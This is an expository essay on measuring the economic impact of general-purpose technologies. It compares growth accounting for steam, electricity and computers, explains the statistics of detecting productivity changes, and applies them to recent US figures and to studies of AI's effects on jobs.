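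The table below compares steam, electricity, and information and communications technology (computers, software and telecommunications equipment). The steam figures are from Crafts's published 2004 article, reprinted in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). The others are from *Growth accounting in economic history* (Crafts and Woltjer, 2021).

| Technology and country | Period | Total (percentage points a year) | Gain from use | Gain from production |
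|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1760–1800 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| | 1800–1830 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| | 1830–1850 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| | 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| | 1870–1910 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Electricity, United States | 1899–1919 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| | 1919–1929 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| | 1919–1929, with estimated spillovers | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| | 1929–1941 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
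| Information and communications technology, United States | 1974–1995 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| | 2004–2012 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Steam added almost nothing to British labour productivity growth before 1830. Productivity grew by about 0.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830, and steam contributed less than a tenth of that. In an older calculation, the historian Nick von Tunzelmann similarly estimated that without Watt's engine Britain's national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 per cent lower.

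The main reason was cost. Water power remained cheaper for most users, and steam did not match its total capacity until 1830, when Britain had about 160,000 horsepower of each. Early engines worked at low pressure and burned a great deal of coal. Work that took about 30 pounds of coal in a Newcomen engine, the type that preceded Watt's, took 12.5 pounds in a Watt engine, 5 in a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century, and 2 in the best engines of the early twentieth century. High pressure required better boilers, which were too expensive to be worthwhile for textile mills until the 1840s, and engineers did not understand why high pressure saved so much coal until physicists had worked out the theory of heat. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farms and most services used hardly any.

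Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, places steam's peak contribution to growth about a hundred years after Watt's invention. The low initial contribution is much better established than the peak. The estimate for 1870–1910 rose from 0.21 points in the 2003 working paper to 0.31 in the published version. Crafts and Woltjer combine the periods before 1870 into one, from 1830 to 1870, and estimate a contribution of 0.30 points for those years. With the periods divided this way, steam's contribution reached a plateau rather than a peak in the third quarter of the nineteenth century.

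The length of the lag also depends on what one counts as steam. In the working paper, railways supplied about two thirds of steam's contribution to growth for 1850–1870. The first major line, between Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830, so railways had their largest effect within forty years. Stationary engines, the kind Watt improved, were still adding slightly more to growth after 1870 than before. Much of the famous century of delay was the time it took to find a new use for the steam engine, and the lag is fairly short if measured from 1830.

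### Electricity and the redesign of factories

Electricity gave American growth its largest boost about forty years after the first commercial power stations opened. The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Economists were puzzled that productivity growth had almost vanished just as microelectronics and other major innovations were appearing. David argued that they would be less surprised if they knew what had happened when factories changed from steam to electric power.

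In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned shafts that ran under the ceilings, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Every machine had to stand near a shaft, so the shafts determined the factory's layout. Buildings needed several storeys to keep the shafts short, and heavy frames to support the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use. Many of the first factory owners to buy electric motors used them to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but left the factory's design unchanged.

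The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor, known as unit drive. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials between them more easily. They could also construct lighter, single-storey buildings, which saved capital. But a firm with a sound steam-driven factory had little reason to pull it down, and nobody had much experience designing the new kind. David found that it took a generation for factories to adopt layouts that made full use of electric power.

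Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by 0.5 per cent a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.3 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Gavin Wright found that productivity accelerated more in industries that had adopted unit drive more widely. Their results imply that unit drive added 2.4 percentage points a year to manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. This gain is a spillover, meaning that users receive it beyond the income the equipment earns for its owners, and the basic formula does not include it.

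Electricity's estimated importance depends largely on how that spillover is counted. In *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts (2001) multiplied the 2.4 points by manufacturing's share of the economy, roughly 30 per cent, to get 0.7 points a year for the country. The other gains brought electricity's total for the 1920s to 0.98 points, more than computers had added before the mid-1990s. Twenty years later, Crafts and Woltjer put the total for the same decade at 0.37, even with spillovers. In the earlier paper, Crafts had aimed for upper bounds where he could. Both estimates depend on the comparison between industries, so gains from any other improvements that the same industries made in the 1920s would also count as gains from unit drive.

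### Computers

When Oliner and Sichel first applied growth accounting to computers, in 1994, they found that computer hardware had added only 0.16 percentage points a year to American output growth between 1970 and 1992. The contribution stayed small when they assumed that computers earned unusually high returns, or that the official figures missed a large amount of output. It remained small even after including software and the labour of computer staff, which roughly doubled it. They concluded that the computer puzzle was "more apparent than real", because hardware was too small a part of the capital stock to have added much to growth.

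They also forecast that even if businesses kept buying hardware and software at a rapid pace, this alone would probably not speed up growth much, because computers would likely remain a small share of the capital stock.

The pickup began about two years later. Crafts (2001) reports their updated estimates, which put the contribution of information and communications technology at 0.69 points a year for 1974–1990, 0.79 for 1991–1995 and 1.86 for 1996–2000. These numbers exceed the original 0.16 partly because they include software, communications equipment and the gains from making computers and chips. But the contribution from using hardware alone tripled, from 0.21 points in the early 1990s to 0.65 in the late 1990s.

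Oliner and Sichel had been right about hardware's share of income, which rose only from 1.4 to 1.8 per cent. But growth of the hardware stock doubled from 17.5 to 35.9 per cent a year as prices fell faster, and productivity growth in semiconductor manufacturing more than doubled. Growth accounting could explain why computers had contributed so little up to 1992, but a forecast also needed a prediction of how fast the technology would improve, which growth accounting could not provide. According to Crafts and Woltjer, the contribution to growth later fell from 1.50 percentage points a year in 1995–2004 to 0.64 in 2004–2012.

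Crafts concludes instead that computers affected growth unusually quickly compared with steam and electricity. The microchip dated only from 1959, yet information and communications technology was already adding about 0.7 percentage points a year to American growth before Solow made his remark about computers. Steam never added that much in any period. Crafts and Woltjer write that, to an economic historian, "the true paradox" is that anyone regarded Solow's observation as a paradox. Crafts had already argued in 2001 that the puzzle came mostly from unrealistic expectations.

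The comparison somewhat favors computers, because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, while Crafts had no quality-adjusted prices for steam engines or electric motors. With the adjustment, a faster computer at the same price counts as a larger quantity. He estimates that this raises the computer figures by a little under 0.2 points in total. Without it, the figure for computers before 1995 would still be far higher than the one for steam, but roughly equal to his 2001 estimate for electricity between 1899 and 1929.

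The comparison also does not fully answer Solow, who was complaining that total growth had slowed. If computers were adding 0.7 points a year, the contribution of everything else must have fallen by more than the total did, and that fall still needs explaining. Crafts (2001) accepts that part of the paradox remains, because computers had not yet produced spillovers as large as those from electrifying factories.

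### The productivity J-curve

The productivity J-curve is one explanation for the missing gains. When firms adopt a new technology, they use labour and equipment to retrain staff and reorganise work. This leaves them with something valuable, but national accountants mostly treat it as a cost of doing business. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) calls the result intangible capital and shows that leaving it out makes measured productivity growth too low at first and too high later.

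For example, in a hypothetical economy, a fixed number of workers and machines can always produce 100 units of goods a year. In each of years 1 and 2, the economy diverts 4 units' worth of effort to reorganising around a new technology. This unrecorded investment lasts indefinitely and earns 25 per cent a year, starting the year after it is made.

| Year | Unrecorded investment | Extra goods from earlier unrecorded investment | Measured output | Growth of measured productivity |
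|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 96 | −4.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 97 | +1.0% |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 102 | +5.2% |

Efficiency in this economy never changes. Measured productivity falls in year 1 because the accounts omit 4 units of output, and jumps in year 3 because the uncounted investment has ended and is now producing returns. An economist who saw only the last two columns would report a slump followed by a boom. The 2 extra units in year 3 are real goods, but they are the return on 8 units of earlier investment, and proper accounts would attribute them to capital.

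Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a general expression for the error. With the shares taken from total output, including the unrecorded part, it comes to:

error in measured productivity growth = (income share of intangible capital × growth of that capital) − (output share of unrecorded investment × (growth of unrecorded investment − measured productivity growth))

A positive error means that official growth is too high. The expression limits how much weak growth the J-curve can explain, because unrecorded investment lowers measured growth only while that investment is growing faster than measured productivity. If firms spend the same amount on reorganisation every year, measured output is lower than it should be, but its growth rate soon recovers. The J-curve could therefore explain ten years of weak growth only if unrecorded investment kept rising for most of that time.

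They estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If a firm's market value rises by more than it has spent on recorded capital, they attribute the difference to intangibles it built at the same time. When they apply this method to computer hardware and software in the United States, total factor productivity is 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The widening gap implies that official figures understated growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year in between. They found that the effects for AI were "small but growing".

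These estimates depend on the accuracy of the market's valuations. Investors may pay more for a firm because it has retrained its staff well, but also because it has gained a monopoly or because they are caught up in a bubble, and the method can't easily distinguish these causes. Still, the paper goes further than the general argument that new technologies take time, which is the kind of argument Solow objected to, because it ties the dip to a quantity that researchers can try to measure.

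In February 2026, Brynjolfsson said that the United States had entered a "harvest phase". In the model, official figures overstate the growth of total factor productivity during this phase, because the returns on hidden capital show up as greater efficiency. If he was right, some of the improvement he pointed to came from work that firms had done years before, and it would fade unless they kept investing.

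### What the method assumes

The income share of a technology is the most important number in the formula, and nobody observes it. A company's accounts don't show how much of its revenue its computers earned. Oliner and Sichel followed the US Bureau of Labor Statistics and inferred the figure from what a computer would have to earn to be worth buying:

required yearly earnings = value of the equipment × (normal rate of return + rate at which the equipment loses value)

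If the normal return is 10 per cent and a $1,000 computer loses 25 per cent of its value in a year, the computer has to earn $350 that year to cover both. The method assumes that it did, and also assumes competitive markets, constant returns to scale (doubling all inputs doubles output) and no spillovers.

Growth accounting assumes that computers earned a normal return, so it cannot show that they were productive. If half of all computers sat unused, the formula would credit them with the same contribution, and the waste would appear as lower total factor productivity in the rest of the economy. Several studies in the 1980s and early 1990s found that computers earned less than other investments, while others, including one by Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, found that they earned much more. Growth accounting could not settle the disagreement. Crafts's claim that computers were making an impressive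 contribution by the 1980s depends on the assumption of a normal return. Oliner and Sichel's conclusion that hardware made only a small difference is safer, because it held even when they assumed much higher returns.

Even if the shares are right, the formula leaves out what firms would have bought instead of computers, so it can't show what growth would have been without them. Crafts calls his estimates gross for this reason. His 2003 paper says they leave open the harder question of how much faster productivity grew because of the technology. Answering that would require modelling other investment in a world without computers, accounting for both what computers displaced and what they encouraged.

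The economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw deny that total factor productivity measures technological change at all. They argue that it captures, at best, the gains from an innovation beyond the full cost of developing it. A firm might spend $10 million on research and find a new process that earns only a normal return on that money. If statisticians count the research as an investment, the extra capital fully explains the extra output, and total factor productivity does not rise, even though the firm now makes its product in a completely different way.

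Crafts and Woltjer, who defend growth accounting, accept much of this. They write that total factor productivity growth "is not a synonym for technological change". It can understate technological change, for instance when new methods arrive inside new machines and the accounts record them as more capital. It can also overstate it, because a country that stops wasting labour and equipment will become more productive without inventing anything. Total factor productivity fell in much of Africa over the last decades of the twentieth century, probably not because people there lost technical knowledge. The formula for a single technology deals with part of the problem, since it counts the gain from installing new machines as well as the gain in total factor productivity.

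Crafts's estimates for steam leave out spillovers, but he argues that these don't overturn his results. Spillovers were small before 1850, because the great inventions in textile machinery had been designed for other sources of power and canals had already allowed cities such as Birmingham and Manchester to grow. They may have been considerable after 1850. The Corliss engine, first installed in Britain in 1861, ran more evenly and efficiently and helped manufacturers build larger factories in towns, while steamships cut the cost of trade. Adding these gains would strengthen the finding that steam had its main effect late.

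He also tried an extreme case in the 2001 paper, crediting steam with all the productivity gains in cotton, wool and iron, the industries that used it most heavily. Those gains added about 0.22 points a year to British growth between 1780 and 1860. Including them would raise steam's contribution between 1830 and 1860 from 0.26 points to about 0.48, which is still below the 0.69 that he reports for computers before 1990. This is a good answer for the period it covers, but it is less informative about the decades after 1860, when by his own account spillovers were probably larger and nobody has measured them well.

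### Whether the lags have become shorter

Each of Crafts's three technologies took less time to affect growth than the one before. Steam took 80 to 100 years from Watt's patent, electricity about 40 from the first power stations, and computers at most 35 from the microchip. But there are only three cases, and each lag depends on the starting point chosen. The lag for computers would be more than a decade longer if counted from the first electronic computers of the 1940s, and counting from the Liverpool and Manchester railway would shorten the lag for steam by sixty years.

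In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn used records of 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries to estimate how long each technology took to reach each country after its invention. The average lag was 45 years, but it varied widely and was shorter for newer technologies.

Their results are good evidence that inventions now reach new countries faster, but weaker evidence about growth in the country that has a technology first. The lag they estimate ends when people adopt the technology, and most of the delay before electricity raised productivity came after that. American factory owners could buy electric motors well before 1900, but the surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, after they had rebuilt their factories. A shorter delay between invention and adoption would have done little to speed up the rebuilding.

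## How long a change in productivity takes to detect

After a technology begins to raise productivity growth, economists need years of data to tell the rise from chance. Growth varies from year to year because of recessions, recoveries and measurement errors, and a lasting rise stands out only once these ups and downs average out. Detection takes longer when the rise is smaller or when growth normally varies more.

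### The formula

Suppose average productivity growth rises by d percentage points in a known year and stays at the new level. Growth in single years still varies around the new average with a standard deviation of s, so about two thirds of years fall within s of it. Averaging growth over the n years since the rise reduces the standard deviation to s/√n, because good and bad years partly cancel out.

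She decides to announce a change only if the new average differs from the old one by at least 1.96 × s/√n. If nothing had changed, chance would produce a gap that large 5 per cent of the time. But a true rise of exactly 1.96 × s/√n would pass her test only half the time, since bad luck is as likely as good. For an 80 per cent chance of passing, the rise has to be larger by another 0.84 × s/√n. Setting d equal to 2.8 × s/√n and solving for n gives:

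years needed = (2.8 × s ÷ d)²

With s at 1.5 percentage points, the waits are:

| Lasting rise in annual growth (percentage points) | Years needed for an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | a little over 4 |
| 10 | the first annual figure is enough |

Because of the square, a rise half as large takes four times as long to detect.

A standard deviation of 1.5 points is about right for the United States. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2004), in *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth*, found that the standard deviation of annual productivity growth was about the same size as each of the two large shifts in its trend since the Second World War, which were about 1.5 points each. The trend fell from about 3 per cent to 1.5 per cent in the 1970s and returned to nearly 3 per cent in the late 1990s. Their annual figures for 1990 to 2003 have a slightly smaller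 standard deviation, 1.3, which would shorten the time needed to detect a one-point rise from 18 years to 13.

These waits are long compared with the booms economists would like to detect. In Crafts and Woltjer's figures, the contribution of information and communications technology to American growth was 0.73 percentage points a year higher after 1995. By the formula, a rise of that size takes about 33 years to detect, but this one lasted only nine. Steam's peak contribution to British growth was 0.41 percentage points a year, which would take about a century to detect in an economy as variable as the modern American one.

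### Why the real wait is usually longer

The formula optimistically assumes that the economist knows the old average exactly, knows when the change happened, and can treat each year as independent of the others.

In practice the old average comes from a limited number of years, so it has an error of its own. If it rests on m years, the wait becomes:

1 ÷ years needed = (d ÷ (2.8 × s))² − 1 ÷ m

With the twelve years from 2007 to 2019 as the baseline, a two-point rise takes seven years to detect instead of four and a half. The chance of detecting a one-point rise never reaches 80 per cent, however long the economist waits, because new data don't improve her estimate of the old average. She could extend the baseline further back, but only by wrongly assuming that the trend was the same in the 1990s as in the 2010s.

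A change is also harder to detect when its date is unknown. A researcher who tries every possible year and picks the one with the largest difference will often find a large difference by luck, so the test has to require stronger evidence. Edge and colleagues ran a test of this kind on American productivity outside farming from 1948 to 2003, a period that includes the slowdown of the 1970s. Chance alone would have produced a break as clear as the one they found about 10 per cent of the time, so the result missed the usual 5 per cent standard. The test looked for a single break, but the trend fell and then recovered, which probably made a single break harder to see. When they included farming, the probability dropped to about 1 per cent, so the choice between two similar measures can decide whether a change counts as significant.

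If good years tend to follow good years, each new figure adds less information. A correlation of 0.2 between neighbouring years makes the wait about 50 per cent longer. The correlation can also be negative, for example when a rebound follows a recession, which makes the wait shorter than the formula suggests.

### How economists recognised the acceleration of the 1990s

Economists now generally date the acceleration in American productivity to the mid-1990s. To find out when people noticed it, Edge and colleagues collected the estimates of long-run productivity growth that forecasters published at the start of each year. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (CEA) each publish an estimate, and the Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF) averages the answers of private economists. The last column of the table gives the official figure for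 1996 productivity growth as it stood at each date.

| Start of | CBO | CEA | SPF | Edge and colleagues' rule | Growth in 1996, as then published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | |
| 1996 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | |
| 1997 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 1998 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1999 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 2000 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
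| 2001 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 |

The CBO began to raise its estimate of trend productivity growth in 1998, but the White House economists and the private forecasters hardly raised theirs until 2000, four or five years after the acceleration began. Individual economists were no quicker. In 1997 Alan Blinder put the trend at 1.1 per cent, the average of the previous 23 years. Robert Gordon raised his estimate from 1.85 per cent in 1999 to 2.25 in 2000 and 2.5 in 2003.

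The slowdown of the 1970s took about as long to recognise. The CEA put trend growth at 2.8 per cent in 1970, 2.4 in 1974, 2.1 in 1977 and 1.5 in 1979.

For a shift as large as the standard deviation, the formula gives about eight years for an 80 per cent chance of detection and four for an even chance. The forecasters took roughly as long as a test with even odds of success. They weren't running a significance test, though, and Edge and colleagues show that a much simpler rule reproduces what they did:

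new estimate of the trend = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

This is a basic form of the Kalman filter, which tracks a slowly changing hidden quantity from noisy measurements. If the old estimate of trend growth is 1.3 per cent and measured growth comes in at 3.3, the estimate rises by 0.23 points and the rest of the difference counts as noise. After a permanent shift in the trend, the estimate takes nearly six years to move halfway to the new rate.

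The multiplier depends on how much of the variation in growth comes from changes in the trend rather than noise. Edge and colleagues took their multiplier from an earlier study of GDP, and they warn that such estimates are very uncertain. In one study the 90 per cent confidence interval included zero, the value for a trend that never changes. A larger multiplier makes the rule's estimate respond faster to changes in the trend, but also more strongly to noise. With a multiplier of 0.219, the estimate fell to 0.8 per cent in 1997, just as the actual trend was rising, and climbed to 3.2 per cent by 2004, when the forecasters' estimates were 2.1 to 2.6 per cent.

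Edge and colleagues blame much of the delay on the official data. At the start of 1997, statisticians reported that productivity had grown by 0.2 per cent in 1995 and 0.7 per cent in 1996, which looked like a slowdown. Two years later they had raised the 1996 figure to 2.5 per cent, a revision larger than the standard deviation of growth. In late 1999 they also changed how they measured output, which added 0.4 points a year to GDP growth in 1987–1994 but only 0.2 points in 1995–1998. This raised estimates of the trend but made the acceleration look slightly smaller.

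Their own table suggests that better data would not have helped much. When they apply the same rule to the revised figures of 2004, the dip of 1997 and the jump of 2000 disappear, and the estimate climbs more smoothly. But it is still only 1.9 per cent in 2000, the same as with the figures economists had at the time. Revisions explain why forecasters changed their minds so abruptly, but the delay was due more to the ordinary variation in growth.

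### Using more than productivity

Adding other series that should share the same trend can shorten the wait. If three series all rose by one point and had equal, independent noise, averaging them would cut the wait from 18 years to six. Real economic series move together in recessions, so the actual gain is smaller.

In *Tracking the new economy*, Kahn and Rich (2003) combined productivity data with data on consumption and workers' pay. In standard growth theory, both follow productivity in the long run. People should increase their spending much more when they expect a permanent rise in income than when they have one lucky year. Kahn and Rich assumed that the trend shared by the three series was always in a state of either high or low growth, and estimated the probability of each. Productivity data alone gave them too little evidence of a change between states. With all three series, they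 found a move to low growth in the early 1970s and a return to high growth in the mid-1990s. The version published in 2007 dates the return to 1997.

They later claimed that the model could detect a change within a year or two, whereas forecasters had needed four or five. But the model's task was easier, because it only had to distinguish between two growth rates, and the data used to estimate it already contained examples of both. If AI pushed trend growth to 6 per cent, a two-state model would classify growth as high but could not show that it had exceeded the higher of the two rates.

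Its record after the 1990s is also doubtful. *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, by Kahn and Rich, reported in 2006 that the trend remained strong despite some weak recent figures. Growth then averaged only 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019. If the slowdown came with the financial crisis, the model was right in 2006. But *Following the Trend*, by Antolin-Diaz, Drechsel and Petrella, found evidence that the slowdown started before the crisis. They tracked long-run growth with a broader model that also allows the volatility of the economy to change, and they too say that their model can detect such shifts promptly with the data available at the time. The best test of such a model would be a shift that happens after its publication.

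### The official figures for 2024 to 2026

When Brynjolfsson announced the AI take-off in February 2026, the government had not yet published a productivity figure for 2025. His figure of 2.7 per cent was an estimate. So was the 1.9 per cent that Mint reported the same month, which was based on output growth and total hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published the first official figure, 2.2 per cent, in *Productivity and Costs* (2026) on 5 March. It lowered the figure to 2.1 per cent later that month, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*.

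His estimate was too high mainly because he had used a figure of 3.7 per cent for annualised GDP growth in the fourth quarter. The first official estimate was 1.4 per cent, partly because of a government shutdown. The official figures also weaken the idea that 2025 was a turning point. Productivity grew by 2.0 per cent in 2023 and 3.0 per cent in 2024, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*, so growth slowed in 2025.

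None of these figures is unusual. If growth averages 1.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, about one ordinary year in three would reach 2.1 per cent, and one in five would reach 2.7. The pattern Brynjolfsson pointed to, strong output with little hiring, is also common. Mint notes that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. By the formula, a lasting rise from 1.4 to 2.7 per cent takes about ten years to detect.

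Quarterly figures arrive sooner but are much noisier. The Bureau publishes them as annualised rates, the growth that would result if the quarter's pace continued for a year, which magnifies small errors. In March 2026 the Bureau cut its estimate of output growth in the previous quarter from 2.6 to 1.5 per cent, which lowered estimated productivity growth by a full percentage point, according to Haver Analytics' *Productivity Growth* (2026). The correction was about a quarter of one per cent of the quarter's output. The table compares some recent quarters, in per cent.

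| Quarter | First estimate, annualised | Later estimate, annualised | Growth on the same quarter a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 1.9 (first estimate) |
| Fourth, 2025 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.5 (revised) |
| Second, 2026 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 (first estimate) |
| Third, 2026 | 3.6 | | 2.1 (first estimate) |

The annualised quarterly rates range from 1.4 to 5.2 per cent, while growth over a full year stays close to 2 per cent. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics announced a quarterly rate of 4.9 per cent, the fastest in two years, but productivity was only 1.9 per cent higher than a year earlier.

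The Bureau released its first estimate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2026 on 5 November. Output grew at an annual rate of 3.7 per cent and hours at 0.1 per cent, which gives the 3.6 per cent in the table. Economists had expected 2.8 per cent, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. The Bureau may well raise its estimate. RTTNews' *U.S. GDP Surges Much More Than Previously Estimated In Q3* (2026) reports that on 25 November the Commerce Department raised its estimate of GDP growth for the same quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. If the estimate of hours stays the same, productivity growth should rise by roughly a percentage point.

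A longer average in the November release is a better guide to the trend. Productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year since the end of 2019, against 1.5 per cent a year from 2007 to 2019, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The difference of 0.7 points over nearly seven years is about 1.2 standard errors, well short of the 1.96 that the test requires. It would fall slightly short even if the standard deviation were only 1 and the earlier average were treated as exact. With a standard deviation of 1.5, a rise of this size takes about 36 years to detect. The rise may still be real, and if it lasted, output per hour after twenty years would be about 15 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been. But the recent average starts three years before the release of ChatGPT, so it can't show whether growth rose before or after businesses began using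 generative AI.

### Explosive growth and its early stages

Growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, the rate in one of the definitions of transformative AI, would be easy to detect. Productivity growth in a single year has to exceed its average by about 2.9 points to pass the test. A jump of ten points is so far above that threshold that the choice of baseline, the date of the change and ordinary revisions would hardly matter. Economists might not even wait for the annual figure, since the Bureau publishes its first quarterly estimate about five weeks after the quarter ends, but they would want more than one quarter of data. According to Trading Economics' *United States Nonfarm Productivity QoQ* (2026), the highest quarterly rate since 1947 was 20.9 per cent in the second quarter of 2020, when the pandemic cut working hours even faster than output.

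A gradual start would be much harder to see. Suppose AI adds a quarter of a point to growth in its first year of measurable effect, and the addition doubles every year after that. The chance that a single year's figure stands out above normal variation is then:

| Year | Extra growth (percentage points) | Chance that the year's figure stands out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 5% |
| 3 | 1 | 10% |
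| 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 5 | 4 | 76% |
| 6 | 8 | over 99% |
| 7 | 16 | almost certain |

Even with no extra growth, the chance would be 2.5 per cent, so the economy in the first two years is nearly indistinguishable from an ordinary one. Detection becomes likely in year 5, two years before the extra growth reaches 16 points. If the extra growth doubled every three years instead, the same two doublings would take six years, and economists would have more time to average out the noise.

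The official figures since 2024 fit the first three years of this path about as well as they fit an economy in which nothing has changed.

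## Separating a technology from other causes: wages and jobs

Household surveys and payroll records cover so many workers that economists can detect changes in pay and employment much sooner than changes in national productivity. Attributing those changes to a new technology is harder, because the people who use it usually differ from those who don't, and the jobs it affects differ from other jobs. Pay and employment might have diverged between these groups even without the technology.

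### Computers, pencils and pay

In 1989, Americans who used a computer at work earned 38 per cent more per hour than those who did not. Krueger (1991), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, tried to find out how much of this gap came from the computers. He used the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households, which asked people in October 1984 and October 1989 whether they used a computer directly in their jobs. The share who did rose from 25 to 37 per cent. Krueger, who published the study in a journal in 1993, fitted an equation of this form to about 13,000 workers in each year:

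log of hourly wage = (contribution of recorded characteristics) + α × (1 for computer users, 0 for others) + (everything the survey did not record)

The premium for using a computer is α, converted to a percentage. Controlling for education, experience, sex, race, union membership and similar characteristics cut the 1989 premium from 38 to 21 per cent. Adding eight broad occupational groups reduced it to 18 per cent. Using 44 narrower groups instead reduced it to 14 per cent, and adding 48 industries to those reduced it to 11. Krueger concluded that computer users earned roughly 10 to 15 per cent more than similar workers, and tentatively attributed this to their use of computers.

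The premium kept shrinking as he added characteristics, so it might have shrunk further if the survey had recorded more of them. This is the problem of selection. Suppose a firm has 100 managers on $30 an hour and 100 clerks on $20, and computers make nobody more productive. If the firm gives computers to 80 of the managers and 20 of the clerks, the average user earns $28 and the average non-user $22, a premium of 27 per cent. Controlling for job title would remove this premium, but not one that arose because the firm gave computers to its most capable clerks and also paid them more.

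Krueger tested whether the wage premium for computer users came from selection. Firms had probably given computers first to the workers who would benefit most. As the number of users grew by half, the new users should have been less exceptional, so a premium that came from selection should have fallen, but it rose slightly. However, pay gaps between more and less skilled workers widened throughout the decade. By Krueger's figures, college graduates' pay advantage over high school graduates grew from 38 per cent in 1979 to 55 per cent in 1989. If computer users were simply more skilled, this widening would also have raised their premium, which could have hidden the fall he was looking for. He also found that the best-rewarded computer task was e-mail, and suspected that this was because senior executives used it.

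DiNardo and Pischke (1997) ran a more direct test in *The returns to computer use revisited*. Using three large surveys of German workers, they found a computer premium very similar to the American one. With the same calculation, they also found large premiums for using calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils. Almost everyone can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. People who use pencils at work tend to have desk jobs, which pay more.

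The pencil serves as a placebo because its true effect on pay is almost certainly zero. A method that finds a large effect for pencils could find one for computers even if computers had no effect. Computers may still have affected pay, but Krueger's comparison can't establish whether they did. Spitz-Oener writes in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* that research on how computer use affects wages effectively stopped after the pencil result, until she resumed it with a later wave of the German data.

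Comparing computer users with non-users could also miss some of the effect of computers on wages. If computers made graduates in general more valuable, employers would have to pay all graduates more, including those without a computer. In *Computing Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Krueger (1997) estimated that computers might explain as much as 30 to 50 per cent of the acceleration in the growth of demand for skill since 1970. The timing makes a large role harder to support. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, from the Levy Economics Institute, finds that most of the growth in inequality since 1979 happened in the early 1980s. Fewer than 10 per cent of American workplaces had a personal computer in 1984, though a quarter of workers already used a computer of some kind.

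### Young workers in exposed jobs

Many studies of AI and employment compare occupations by their AI exposure, an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or assist. Researchers often rate exposure from descriptions of tasks, not from which workers get the tools, which avoids the kind of selection that affected Krueger's estimate. But exposed occupations are mostly office jobs, much like the jobs in which Germans used pencils, so anything else that affects office jobs can look like an effect of AI.

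The most prominent of these studies, *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. It was first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. Its main sample contains between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, using ratings that OpenAI's GPT-4 helped produce, and follows workers of different ages within each group.

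From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. The headline figure compares the two:

shortfall = 1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19 per cent

Young workers later held 89 exposed jobs for every 100 they had held in 2022. They would have held 110 if their employment in these jobs had kept pace with their employment elsewhere. Older workers showed no comparable gap. The shortfall came from reduced hiring, since young workers in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. Base pay hardly changed.

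Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported a headline figure of 13 per cent in the first version and 16 per cent in a later update, but they then changed the measure, so neither figure is directly comparable with 19 per cent. On the current measure, the gap was 15 per cent in July 2025 and widened by four percentage points over the following eleven months.

The earlier figures took account of shocks to individual firms. If a bank that employs many young people in exposed jobs has a bad year and hires nobody, its freeze would look like an effect of AI. Comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm in the same month avoids this, because a freeze that affects all the jobs equally cancels out. The results of this comparison have become less clear. Brynjolfsson and colleagues originally reported a decline of 11 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. With the sample rules of the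 first version, that decline is now about 5 per cent and not statistically significant. In the next most exposed fifth, it is about 12 per cent, close to the original figure. With looser rules, the declines are 7 and 11 per cent, and both are significant. An effect of AI should be largest where exposure is highest, but under both sets of rules the decline is larger in the second group. The estimates are imprecise enough that chance could explain this.

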